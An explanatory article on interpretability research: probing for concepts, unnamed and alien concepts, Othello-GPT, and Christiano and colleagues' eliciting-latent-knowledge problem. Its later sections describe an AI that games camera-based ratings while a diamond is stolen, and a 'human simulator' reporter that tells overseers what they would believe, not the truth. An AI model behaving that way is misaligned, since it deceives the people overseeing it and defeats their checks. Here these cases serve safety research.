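# Concepts without human names and the search for new knowledge inside AI models

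## Looking inside a model for knowledge people do not have

Discovery-oriented interpretability is the practice of inspecting a trained AI model to learn something the inspector did not already suspect. It is part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Much interpretability research aims to monitor or control AI systems, but discovery-oriented work treats the model as a source of knowledge about the subject it was trained on, such as proteins, disease or chess.

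The reason to look for new knowledge inside AI models is that some of them do things no person can, such as predicting a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a survey by about thirty researchers, argues that if an AI beats the tools people have designed for a science, it probably represents something about the world that nobody yet knows. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because superhuman performance can have other sources. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists computing power as one possible source, alongside new reasoning over familiar knowledge and knowledge that people lack. A pocket calculator, for example, beats everyone at long division but contains no new knowledge about numbers.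 Superhuman performance therefore makes hidden knowledge plausible, but researchers still have to look inside the model to find it.

A model may hold new knowledge in concepts that people have no word for, in which case nobody can say what to look for.

### Networks, concepts and ontologies

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs are right, and afterwards they hold what the network has learned. Researchers mostly study the network's activations instead, which are the lists of intermediate numbers that each layer computes from an input and passes on. At a given layer, a photograph of a heron produces a different list from a photograph of a bus. A list can contain thousands of numbers, none of which has a name.

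Researchers look for features in this activity. A feature is a direction or other pattern in the activations that somebody proposes as one unit of what the network represents. If a layer has a thousand activations, each input is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and moving in one direction through that space might correspond to pictures with more and more fur. This definition of a feature is loose, and Sharkey and colleagues count the lack of a satisfying formal one among the field's most significant open questions.

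Here, a concept is a way of grouping situations that a person or model uses to predict or decide. Fur and recession are both concepts. By this definition, a network can have a concept without having a mind. The philosopher Tim Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, similarly ties concepts to abilities, not to mental states. Other definitions are narrower. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, work with concepts in the form of natural-language descriptions, which suits their purposes but would exclude any concept that nobody can yet describe.

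An ontology is the whole set of concepts a person or model uses to represent the world. Two ontologies can divide the same subject matter differently. Räz illustrates this with colour words. Speakers of different languages divide a standard palette of colour chips into different numbers of named regions. The boundaries between regions also shift, so a language with more colour words differs by more than having one region split into smaller ones. An ontology mismatch occurs when concepts in one ontology have no simple counterpart in another. Colours are a mild case because anyone can point at a chip to show which colour they mean.

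### Microscope AI

The best-known proposal for extracting a model's knowledge is microscope AI. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), as part of his own interpretation of the views of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. With microscope AI, developers would train a model to predict some body of data, inspect it to find out what it had learned, and use those insights to decide what to do. Developers usually build AI systems to act or give answers instead.

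Olah contrasts Google Translate, which gives its users translations, with an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the program, which would be a microscope. Someone using that interface might learn a regularity of French that no grammarian had written down.

Hubinger returned to the idea in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), which describes training a predictive model, then using transparency tools to learn about the data and guide human decisions. The plan includes checking that the model does not optimise, meaning that it does not search internally for whatever would best serve some goal. The original motive was safety, since a model that takes no actions avoids many of the dangers of one that does. According to Hubinger, Olah did not expect microscopes to compete well with systems that act, and was mostly counting on other uses of interpretability.

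The scientific motive has held up better. Sharkey and colleagues judge that current methods already allow versions of microscope AI. Their examples include chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, and previously unknown visual traits of immune cells that help predict which proteins the cells produce. They also note that most scientists cannot do this work because it requires expertise in machine learning and interpretability, as well as enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a significant new pattern.

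### Confirming and discovering

People who look inside models are doing one of two rather different things. In confirming, the analyst arrives with a concept and asks whether the model has it. In discovering, the analyst arrives with a question and hopes to leave with a concept. Peng and colleagues put this in terms of inputs and outputs. "Does this text mention dogs?" supplies the concept as an input to the method. "What concepts predict engagement on news headlines?" asks for concepts as the output. (Their own candidate for producing such outputs is the sparse autoencoder, which sorts a model's activity into features without labels.)

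A discovery can involve only familiar concepts. Peng and colleagues point out that a researcher who already knows what surprise is might learn that it predicts clicks on headlines. Finding a new link between known concepts is easier than finding a new concept, so success at it is little evidence that anyone can find concepts that people lack.

Researchers have searched AlphaZero both for concepts that people already have and for new ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) mostly covers the first kind. It showed that many concepts chess players use can be read from the network's activations, although the program had never seen a human game. In the same study, a method that needs no labels also found patterns that people could interpret. Schut and colleagues searched the same system for concepts that human games do not contain.

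### How a probe works

The usual way to confirm that a model represents a chosen concept is to train a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to read the concept from the model's internal activity. As a toy example, suppose the concept is "animal" and the layer under study has only two activations.

A person picks some words and labels each one 1 if it names an animal and 0 if it does not. The person then runs every word through the network and records the two activations. Next comes the fitting. A standard statistical procedure, often logistic regression, looks for a weighting of the activations that gives high scores to the words labelled 1 and low scores to the words labelled 0. Say it arrives at this:

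score = activation 1 − 0.5 × activation 2, with "animal" for any score above 0.3

The probe's weights, (1, −0.5), define a direction in the two-dimensional space of activations along which the network may represent "animal". The last step is to test the probe on words that were not used to fit it.

| Word | Used for | Person's label | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Score | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
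| heron | fitting | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 1 |
| goat | fitting | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1 |
| trout | fitting | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 1 |
| ladle | fitting | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0 |
| tax | fitting | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.05 | 0 |
| bridge | fitting | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.05 | 0 |
| otter | testing | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 1 |
| moth | testing | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 |
| spoon | testing | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0 |
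| crane | testing | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1 |

The probe classifies all six fitting words correctly, but this proves little because the fitting procedure chose the weights to suit them. It classifies three of the four held-out words correctly, an accuracy of 75%. It misses "crane" because the person who labeled the word meant the machine, while the activations put it nearer the birds. This is a mistake only relative to that person's label, and nothing inside the network marks it as one.

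Real probes follow the same steps at a larger scale. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested whether three language models represent relations between words, such as synonymy and antonymy. They took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a large English lexical database whose human compilers had labelled the relations, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They placed every pair in three neutral sentences, then fitted probes at every layer on 80% of the pairs and tested them on the other 20%. No word appeared in both sets. In the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at the best layer was 98% for antonyms and 74% for synonyms, compared with about 20% for guessing among the five classes. In the smallest, Pythia-70M, accuracy for synonyms reached 49%.

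A high score shows that the activations carry information about the concept, but as Sharkey and colleagues stress, the network may not use that information. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

### What only the model has

Schut and colleagues draw two overlapping circles, H for the concepts that people hold and M for the concepts that a model holds. The overlap, M∩H, contains what both have, such as the familiar chess concepts that probes can read from AlphaZero. H−M contains what people have and the model lacks. For example, AlphaZero presumably has no concept of a nervous opponent. M−H contains what only the model has, including the knowledge researchers hope to find. Schut and colleagues illustrate M−H with move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a very strong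 move that surprised both Lee and the commentators.

Probes like these operate in the overlap. Ontology identification, the problem of finding which parts of a model's representation correspond to given human concepts, does too. It comes up in research on eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows). Schut and colleagues think most interpretability research has stayed within the overlap, and they set out to enlarge H by teaching people some of what lies outside it.

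They define H broadly, as concepts, knowledge and the capabilities these enable. Their M−H therefore includes new connections between old concepts as well as new concepts, and the link between surprise and clicks would count if people had not known it. People can describe a new connection between old concepts in existing words as soon as somebody finds it, but existing words may not be enough to describe a new concept.

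### Three grades of unfamiliar concept

Some concepts that people lack are harder to acquire than others. The three grades below are this reference's own working distinction, not a standard scale.

An *unlabelled concept* has no name yet, but a short phrase in existing words would identify it. For example, English has no common word for the dry patch that a parked car leaves on the road after rain, but anyone who reads that phrase can find one.

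A *teachable concept* is one that no short phrase captures but that people can learn to apply from examples. A schoolteacher, for instance, can recognise each pupil's handwriting. Asked to describe one pupil's writing, the teacher might say "cramped, with big loops", which would also describe many other pupils' writing. But a colleague could learn to recognise it from signed homework. Schut and colleagues found AlphaZero's chess concepts similarly hard to label without oversimplifying. They roughly describe one as dynamic manoeuvres of the pieces across the whole board, which would not help anyone choose a move, so they used example positions to convey the concepts to grandmasters.

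An *alien concept* is one that people cannot learn to apply with any feasible amount of effort. It has no everyday example, because people can already apply everyday concepts. Räz allows that a network may represent content that is inaccessible or incomprehensible to people, though he would not call such content a concept. One successful lesson is enough to show that a concept is teachable, but it is hard to show that a concept is alien, because a lesson may fail only because the examples were poor or the pupils were unsuited to it. Schut and colleagues picked top grandmasters partly because such players might be just strong enough to learn from AlphaZero.

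Other writers use "alien" more loosely. Hubinger reports Olah's hypothesis that models' concepts get clearer to people up to about human-level performance and then become "still crisp but now quite alien". Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, use the word for a measured difference between the layers of a chess network of grandmaster strength. The early layers encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, and the deeper layers with only 50–65%. The drop is evidence that the deeper layers represent the game in some less familiar way, but it does not show whether a person could learn that way, which the strict sense of "alien" depends on.

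A reported find in M−H is hard to check, whatever its grade, because nobody has the right answer to compare it with. A planted testbed is a model or dataset into which designers put known structure. They then score methods for finding structure by comparing the findings with an answer key, their written description of what they planted. In an early example, the "auditing game" that Hubinger describes, one researcher alters a network, perhaps so that it classifies pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher then has to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the cases the network gets wrong.

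## The argument that probes cannot find unnamed concepts

A probe tests for a concept that somebody has chosen in advance. Some researchers suspect that models have some concepts for which nobody could build a probe. The argument has three premises.

1. A probe needs labelled examples of the concept it is meant to detect.
2. Labelling the examples takes someone who can tell the cases where the concept holds from the cases where it does not.
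3. For some concepts that are useful to a model, nobody can tell the cases apart.
4. So nobody can specify a probe for those concepts.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and most of the disagreement is about premise 3.

### The premises and the replies

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that supervised methods, including probes, need labelled data for each concept and cannot discover unknown features. It also reports that probes have beaten sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts when labels are available. One can accept premise 1 for probes and still reply that unsupervised methods can find concepts without labels. If that reply is right, the conclusion still stands but matters much less, because researchers can search with those methods instead.

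Premise 2 is true if "someone" includes programs and records. Software can label the positions in a million board games. Hospital records can label brain scans by whether the patient later had a stroke, even if no radiologist could tell from the scans. But a person still has to choose what the software or the records track. If a model predicts strokes from an unnoticed pattern in the blood vessels, the records label the strokes but not the pattern. None of the main replies is an objection to this premise.

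Premise 3 is about concepts that people could not apply even after hearing a short description. A concept that only lacks a name does not qualify, because a researcher could build a probe for it as soon as somebody thought of it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses colour words to distinguish having a word from having a representation. Russian has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue, and English does not, but an English speaker can easily sort the two.

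One reply to this argument is that models and people arrive at the same concepts, which implies that there are few unnamed concepts, or none. The other is that people can be taught a model's concepts, so although nobody can sort examples by these concepts today, somebody could after some lessons, and could then label examples for a probe.

A weaker argument does not need premise 3. Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside language models, such as sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, because they mostly start from familiar concepts. Probes need labels, and other popular methods need contrasting examples, a fixed list of visual concepts or a description of a personality trait. The published findings are therefore a biased sample, and the lack of strange concepts among them is poor evidence that models have none. This is common sense about sampling,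 but it is not evidence that strange concepts exist.

The sampling point therefore doesn't settle the question either way. Pierucci and colleagues try to go further by counting possible distinctions. A network is always in some internal state, and every set of states defines a possible distinction between the states inside the set and those outside it. A network with N possible states has 2^N such sets, so 300 states would give about 10^90, far more than anyone could describe. If the states form a continuum, there are more sets than finite descriptions in any language. But as they acknowledge, most of these sets are arbitrary, and only experiments can show which ones a network uses. For example, there are infinitely many indescribable sets of temperatures, but a thermostat uses only one distinction, whether the room is colder than the setting.

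Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the opposite conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. Its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability research depends on at least the weak form, but they offer no argument that it is true and invite others to prove or refute it. If the weak form is true, premise 3 may still be true today, but few important concepts would remain permanently beyond human understanding.

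### Olah's curve

The best-known forecast in favour of premise 3 is Chris Olah's curve of how interpretable models are at different levels of ability, which Hubinger describes in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. The curve starts high, because anyone can read the coefficients of a very simple model such as a linear regression. Then it drops. Olah's theory is that somewhat larger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. The curve then rises until about human level, and falls again where Olah expects concepts to turn "alien".

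Olah's evidence for the rise was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is more interpretable than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. The final fall was a hypothesis about models stronger than those Olah had studied, and Hubinger's account gives no example of it.

When asked where the superhuman Go program AlphaGo Zero would sit on the curve, Olah said he could only speculate, but that it probably had abstractions human players lack. He thought ordinary image classifiers probably also have abstractions that people lack until they have spent time studying the models, and said he had learned a lot from them about telling dog breeds apart. He hoped people could understand AlphaGo Zero's abstractions with effort. He expected the falling part of the curve to consist of abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who absorbs them, but take more and more effort to understand.

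On that account, much of the fall would come from concepts that are teachable but increasingly hard to teach as the curve falls. Premise 3 would be true of each one until somebody made the effort to teach it. Strictly alien concepts would begin where teaching took more effort than anyone could make, and the curve doesn't show where that is.

Hubinger doubts that the fall has to happen. He suggests that it results from relying on an unaided human overseer. With an "amplified" overseer, such as a person working with AI assistants, he thinks interpretability might keep rising or level off. This could be enough to supervise a model, but it is less clearly enough to learn from one. An assistant that could sort the cases could also label examples for a probe. The probe might then detect the concept reliably while the person still had no idea what the concept was.

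The fall may also depend on the subject. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that a fall is unlikely for perceptual concepts such as "dog", because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people already use. It argues that a fall is more likely for theoretical concepts, which people themselves keep replacing. Physics, for example, has changed enormously since the ancient Greeks, while the concept of a dog has not. The essay also predicts that AI systems will invent specialised concepts for new activities, much as people invented "pawn" for chess. The argument rests on history, which also gives some reason to hope that people could learn an AI's new concepts, since students now routinely learn physics concepts that were strange when physicists introduced them.

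### Othello-GPT and the choice of categories

A small network trained on the board game Othello shows how much a probe's result can depend on the analyst's categories. In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The network received only lists of moves, not the rules or the board, and learned to predict legal next moves with a 0.01% error rate.

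To find out whether the network tracked the board, Li and colleagues fitted probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. They began with linear probes, which only weight the activations and add them up. The lowest error rate was 20.4%, compared with 26.7% for linear probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, got the error down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network did represent the board, but not in a simple linear form.

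In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network with different labels. They classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, while linear probes for black, white and empty reached only 75%.

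A toy example shows why the colour labels failed. Take one occupied square and suppose the network has two relevant activations. The first is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is.

| About to move | Disc on the square | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Label for "mine" | Label for "black" |
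|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | white | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| White | black | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| White | white | +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe for "mine" only has to read activation 1. A linear probe for "black" needs weights v and w that put v × activation 1 + w × activation 2 above some threshold in both black rows and below it in both white rows. The black rows score v + w and −v − w, and the white rows score −v + w and v − w. Each pair adds up to 0. If both black scores were above the threshold and both white scores below it, the black total would be larger than the white total. The totals are equal, so no choice of weights works.

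The real error rates fit this explanation. About 47% of squares in the test held a disc. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would get about 23.5% of squares wrong, and the linear probes of Li and colleagues got between 20.4% and 23.1% wrong.

The clue to the better labels came from observing the network without a probe. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes noticing that some neurons fired on every other move. One of them responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another on odd moves, and to the reverse on even moves. This made sense if the network sorted discs by owner rather than by color. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probes had worked by reading whose disc it was and whose turn it was, then combining the two.

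Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses these categories. They pushed its activations along the probe's directions to change a disc's owner, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors, down from 2.72 without this intervention.

Later researchers have built on this result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) covers larger models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that they learn the board layout. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses probes for the board state to check its descriptions of individual neurons.

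Linear probes thus went from performing poorly to performing almost perfectly when the analysts changed their categories. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. But every Othello player knows which discs are whose, so the analysts could have applied those labels earlier and simply hadn't thought to try them. The episode therefore supports the weaker argument about where researchers look, but not premise 3.

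The argument also weakens one kind of evidence for alien concepts. Lomasov and colleagues found that probes for human chess concepts do badly in the deeper layers of a strong chess network. The network may be using unfamiliar concepts there, or familiar ones that nobody thought to test.

Even the right labels left part of Othello-GPT's behaviour unexplained. From about move 30 onwards, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler features may be enough late in the game, such as whether the mover's discs surround an empty square. This is a guess, but the feature it proposes can also be described in ordinary words.

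### When a familiar label almost fits

The wrong categories for Othello-GPT produced a bad score, which was at least a sign of a problem, but a human concept very close to the model's can produce a good score and give no such sign. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 inputs. The model's concept holds for 200 of them, the closest human concept also holds for 200, and both hold for 160.

| | Human concept holds | Human concept does not hold | Total |
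|---|---|---|---|
| Model's concept holds | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Model's concept does not hold | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The two concepts agree on 160 + 760 = 920 inputs, or 92%. The human label looks right, but it misses 40 of the 200 cases of the model's concept, or a fifth. Most of the agreement comes from inputs where neither concept holds. With rarer concepts the figure becomes almost meaningless, because two concepts that each hold for 20 inputs and have none in common still agree on 96% of inputs. Looking at examples helps only partly. An analyst who checked five random cases of the model's concept would have about a one in three chance of finding that all five fit the human label.

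Suppose the network has only its own concept, and the analyst fits a probe with the human labels. The probe may well match the network's concept, since nothing closer is available, and score 92%. The analyst would report that the network represents the human concept. In a sense, the probe would have found an unnamed concept and the analyst would have given it the wrong name. This makes the argument's conclusion slightly too strong, because rough labels can lead a probe to a concept that nobody can label exactly. But anything new would be in the 80 inputs where the two concepts differ, and the analyst would probably dismiss those as errors.

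Something similar happens with real probes. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, fitted probes for 148 visual concepts, such as "horse", to an image classifier. They then collected images that the "horse" probe had wrongly flagged as containing a horse, and trained a second probe to detect those images. None of the second probe's training examples contained a horse. Tested on the original concepts, the standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the deliberately wrong ones averaged 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions. Much of a standard probe's score can therefore come from things that tend to accompany the concept.

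Each probe was trained on only 50 positive and 50 negative images, and all of them used the same network, so the gap could be different with more images or another network. The comparison still shows that accuracy alone cannot establish which of several overlapping concepts a probe has found. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues add that people rarely question a probe trained on a concept they chose, but do scrutinise directions from unsupervised methods, because those have no name.

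No one knows how common near-misses are inside models. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) calls for new words to describe models and predicts that even concepts people and machines seem to share will differ on careful inspection. It also warns that researchers want to see human concepts in networks. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, a legal exception that changes how a rule reads, and a late branch that changes a program's result. Most people would call this "violated expectation" and stop investigating, though the feature might follow a narrower pattern that the phrase only approximates.

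*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk as projecting human concepts onto "alien" structure. It cites topic modelling as a precedent. A program groups words that tend to occur together, people name the groups, and the names can make arbitrary groups seem meaningful. Similarly, automatic descriptions of features can score well even when the underlying structure is random.

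Joshi and colleagues argue that what an analyst can establish depends on how the available inputs vary. Testing whether a network separates sentiment from topic requires inputs in which one changes and the other stays the same. In the example above, only the 80 disputed inputs can distinguish the human concept from the model's. The analyst can list them by comparing the probe's outputs with the labels, but still has to work out whether they follow a pattern or are ordinary mistakes.

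## Ontology identification in eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI model to report honestly what it knows about things that people cannot check for themselves. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, posed it in Christiano, Cotra and Xu's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). The Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. This problem, called ontology identification, predates the report. Christiano and colleagues credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older safety group, cite *Ontological crises in artificial agents' value systems* as the first write-up they know of, and regard John Wentworth's "pointers problem" as essentially equivalent.

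The questions in this problem use ordinary concepts, such as whether a diamond is in a room. Anyone can label the easy cases, whereas an unnamed concept has no labels for training a probe. The difficulty is that a model can learn to match all the labels in more than one way.

### The vault and the reporter

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many locks and other devices, in combinations too complicated for its owner to follow. The system considers many possible sequences of actions. For each one, a trained network called the predictor uses the camera footage so far and the proposed actions to predict the video the camera will record next. People rate some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video scores best.

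This works badly if some actions make the video look good without protecting the diamond. The system might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on that, because a system that searches for good-looking videos will tend to find ways around each new camera.

However, the predictor has to predict the video correctly. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief hangs a picture of one in front of the lens, something in its calculation must reflect the picture. This is roughly what Christiano and colleagues mean when they say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They don't formally define knowledge, and limit themselves to cases where they think the word clearly applies.

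"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train the reporter is on situations that people fully understand, perhaps because a weak AI is operating the vault and any tampering is clumsy. Developers would reward it for giving the same answers as people, and hope it keeps answering honestly when a stronger AI does things people cannot follow.

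A reporter is much like a probe, but it can be far larger, and that gives it another way to get the answers right.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

To show what might go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others. Each node has probabilities for its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Inference means fixing the values of the observed nodes and calculating the probabilities of the rest. Real neural networks are more complicated, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a good training method should not fail just because the predictor is this simple.

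The two nets can have different nodes. The human net might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. Someone who knew how the nets corresponded could compute the human node's value by finding which of the predictor's points contain the diamond and checking whether they lie inside the vault.

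A reporter that does this is a *direct translator*. Turning Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" into "black" and "white" is a small, real example of this kind of translation.

A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, then works out what a person who saw them would conclude. Suppose the owner believes that thieves take the diamond on 1% of nights and leave a convincing fake picture on 2% of those nights. On nights without a theft, the camera always shows the diamond. The video then shows a diamond with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.9902, and when it does, the probability that the diamond is there is 0.99 ÷ 0.9902, or about 99.98%. If asked whether the diamond is there, a human simulator would therefore answer "yes" for any video that shows it, even if the predictor's net had a node for the picture in front of the lens.

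| Situation | Diamond in the vault? | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: a quiet night | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Training: a thief carries the diamond out in view | no | no | no | no |
| Training: a thief hangs an obviously crooked photograph | no | no | no | no |
| Later: a perfect fake picture covers the lens | no | yes | no | yes |

The two reporters give identical answers in training, so the developers cannot tell from their scores which one they have. If people mislabel some of the training data, the human simulator scores higher, because it copies their mistakes.

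*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If an evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training may produce one that gives whatever answers the evaluator would judge correct. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and an agent can learn their pattern, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions will answer this way. The theorem does not cover methods that look inside the agent and select for some mechanisms over others.

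Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, so their result shows that the human simulator is a problem even without an ontology mismatch. Christiano and colleagues arrived at ontology mismatch later, by trying to eliminate the human simulator with better training data.

### From better data to ontology mismatch

Christiano and colleagues structure their research as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a plausible situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. The situation doesn't have to be likely, because they want a method that works in the worst case. A counterexample therefore shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but gives little evidence of how often it would fail in practice.

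The builder's first improvement is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits the ninth. An observer who considered only three others would see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitated this observer would answer incorrectly, while a direct translator would answer correctly.

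The breaker replies with a better human simulator, which uses the same human net but does more inference than the observer. It checks for all 100 flaws, so it detects the ninth. The simulator would still fail if the AI exploited something missing from the human net, such as a fact about transistors that lets an attacker corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look innocent to people.

So the builder proposes expanding the human net. AI assistants would help people do science, and the operator would use everything they had learned to plan and label attacks. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that developers can make such assistants safe. They object that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than doing science. For example, they think training a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does could easily take more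 computation than training a stronger successor to the protein-folding program AlphaFold. They want a method that needs only a little more computation than training the original AI, since otherwise developers will be tempted to skip it. With so little extra computation, people might never learn the fact about transistors, and a simulator of these better-educated people would fail to report the attack.

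In the next proposal, *imitative generalisation*, people adopt the results of training directly. A computer searches through possible changes to the human net for the one that lets people make the best predictions. If the search succeeds, people have a net that predicts about as well as the AI's, and they can use it to label harder cases.

The breaker answers with ontology mismatch, in which the net that predicts best may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". People could use it to predict every pixel of the video and still be unable to tell whether anyone had stolen anything.

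Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the special case of eliciting latent knowledge in which a model works by inference in a probabilistic net that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main challenge is to find the correspondence. In 2021 they were unsure whether this case made up 50% or 5% of the problem's remaining difficulty. They thought most of the rest would come from models that learn or pursue goals while running.

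### Penalising the wrong reporter

If no data can distinguish the two reporters, developers might still be able to favour the direct translator because of how it works. One option is to penalise complexity. A human simulator has to contain the whole human net and a procedure for inference, while a direct translator needs only a way to compute each human concept from the predictor's nodes, which sounds simpler.

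But the size of the human net is fixed, while the recipes can get longer as the predictor's net grows. In the following made-up example, a human simulator always takes 1,000,000 parameters.

| Predictor's net | Human concepts covered | Parameters per recipe | Direct translator | Human simulator | Reporter with the lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | translator |
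| Large | 100 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | simulator |
| Large | 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | translator |
| Very large | 1 | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,000,000 | simulator |

Training a separate reporter for each concept helps (third row), because a reporter that simulates a person needs the whole human net to answer even one question. But it helps only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room when the predictor represents rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each extra layer could lengthen the recipe for "person". They admit that the example is unrealistic and that the physical world has finite complexity, but they see no obvious limit that would keep the recipe smaller than the human net.

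"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes penalising computation time as a more promising approach. A human simulator must run inference in the human net for every question, whereas a direct translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. The counterexample is that inference in the human net might be easy enough on the training questions that its computation time stays fixed while the translator's grows. The report leaves open the possibility that a clever set of questions would keep the translator faster.

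Another penalty uses the fact that a direct translator depends on its particular predictor. For example, the translator might answer a question about the diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal. If someone rearranged the predictor's nodes, the translator would produce gibberish, while a human simulator's answers wouldn't change because it reads only the actions and the video. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. But a human simulator could avoid this penalty by memorising what the right predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers for any other. If the predictor is simple to describe, as a simulation of a few physical laws might be, the human simulator would have very little to memorise.

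### Three kinds of mismatch

The difficulty of the translation depends on how the two ontologies differ. In the standard example, the model represents lower-level physics than people do, so people might describe the vault in terms of solid objects while the model represents only atoms. Christiano and colleagues consider this example useful but unlikely. They also think it would be unusually manageable, because scientists could track how the model's new structures produce the familiar ones, and a suitable penalty would probably pick out the right translation fairly easily.

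A second possibility is that the model uses higher-level abstractions that people lack. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that makes long-term predictions about a society using unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants or believes. It could still predict what individuals would say, but if asked what a particular person wants, it might only predict what people would answer.

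They are "by far most worried" about a third kind, messy mismatches, in which the model's structures are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human ones. People might not even recognise them as abstractions. The report's few examples are rather vague: rules of thumb about how to think that are tangled up with beliefs about the world, or direct reasoning about a mass of correlations that has no hierarchy. They are vague partly because the main concern is models that reflect reality usefully but that people lack the language to describe.

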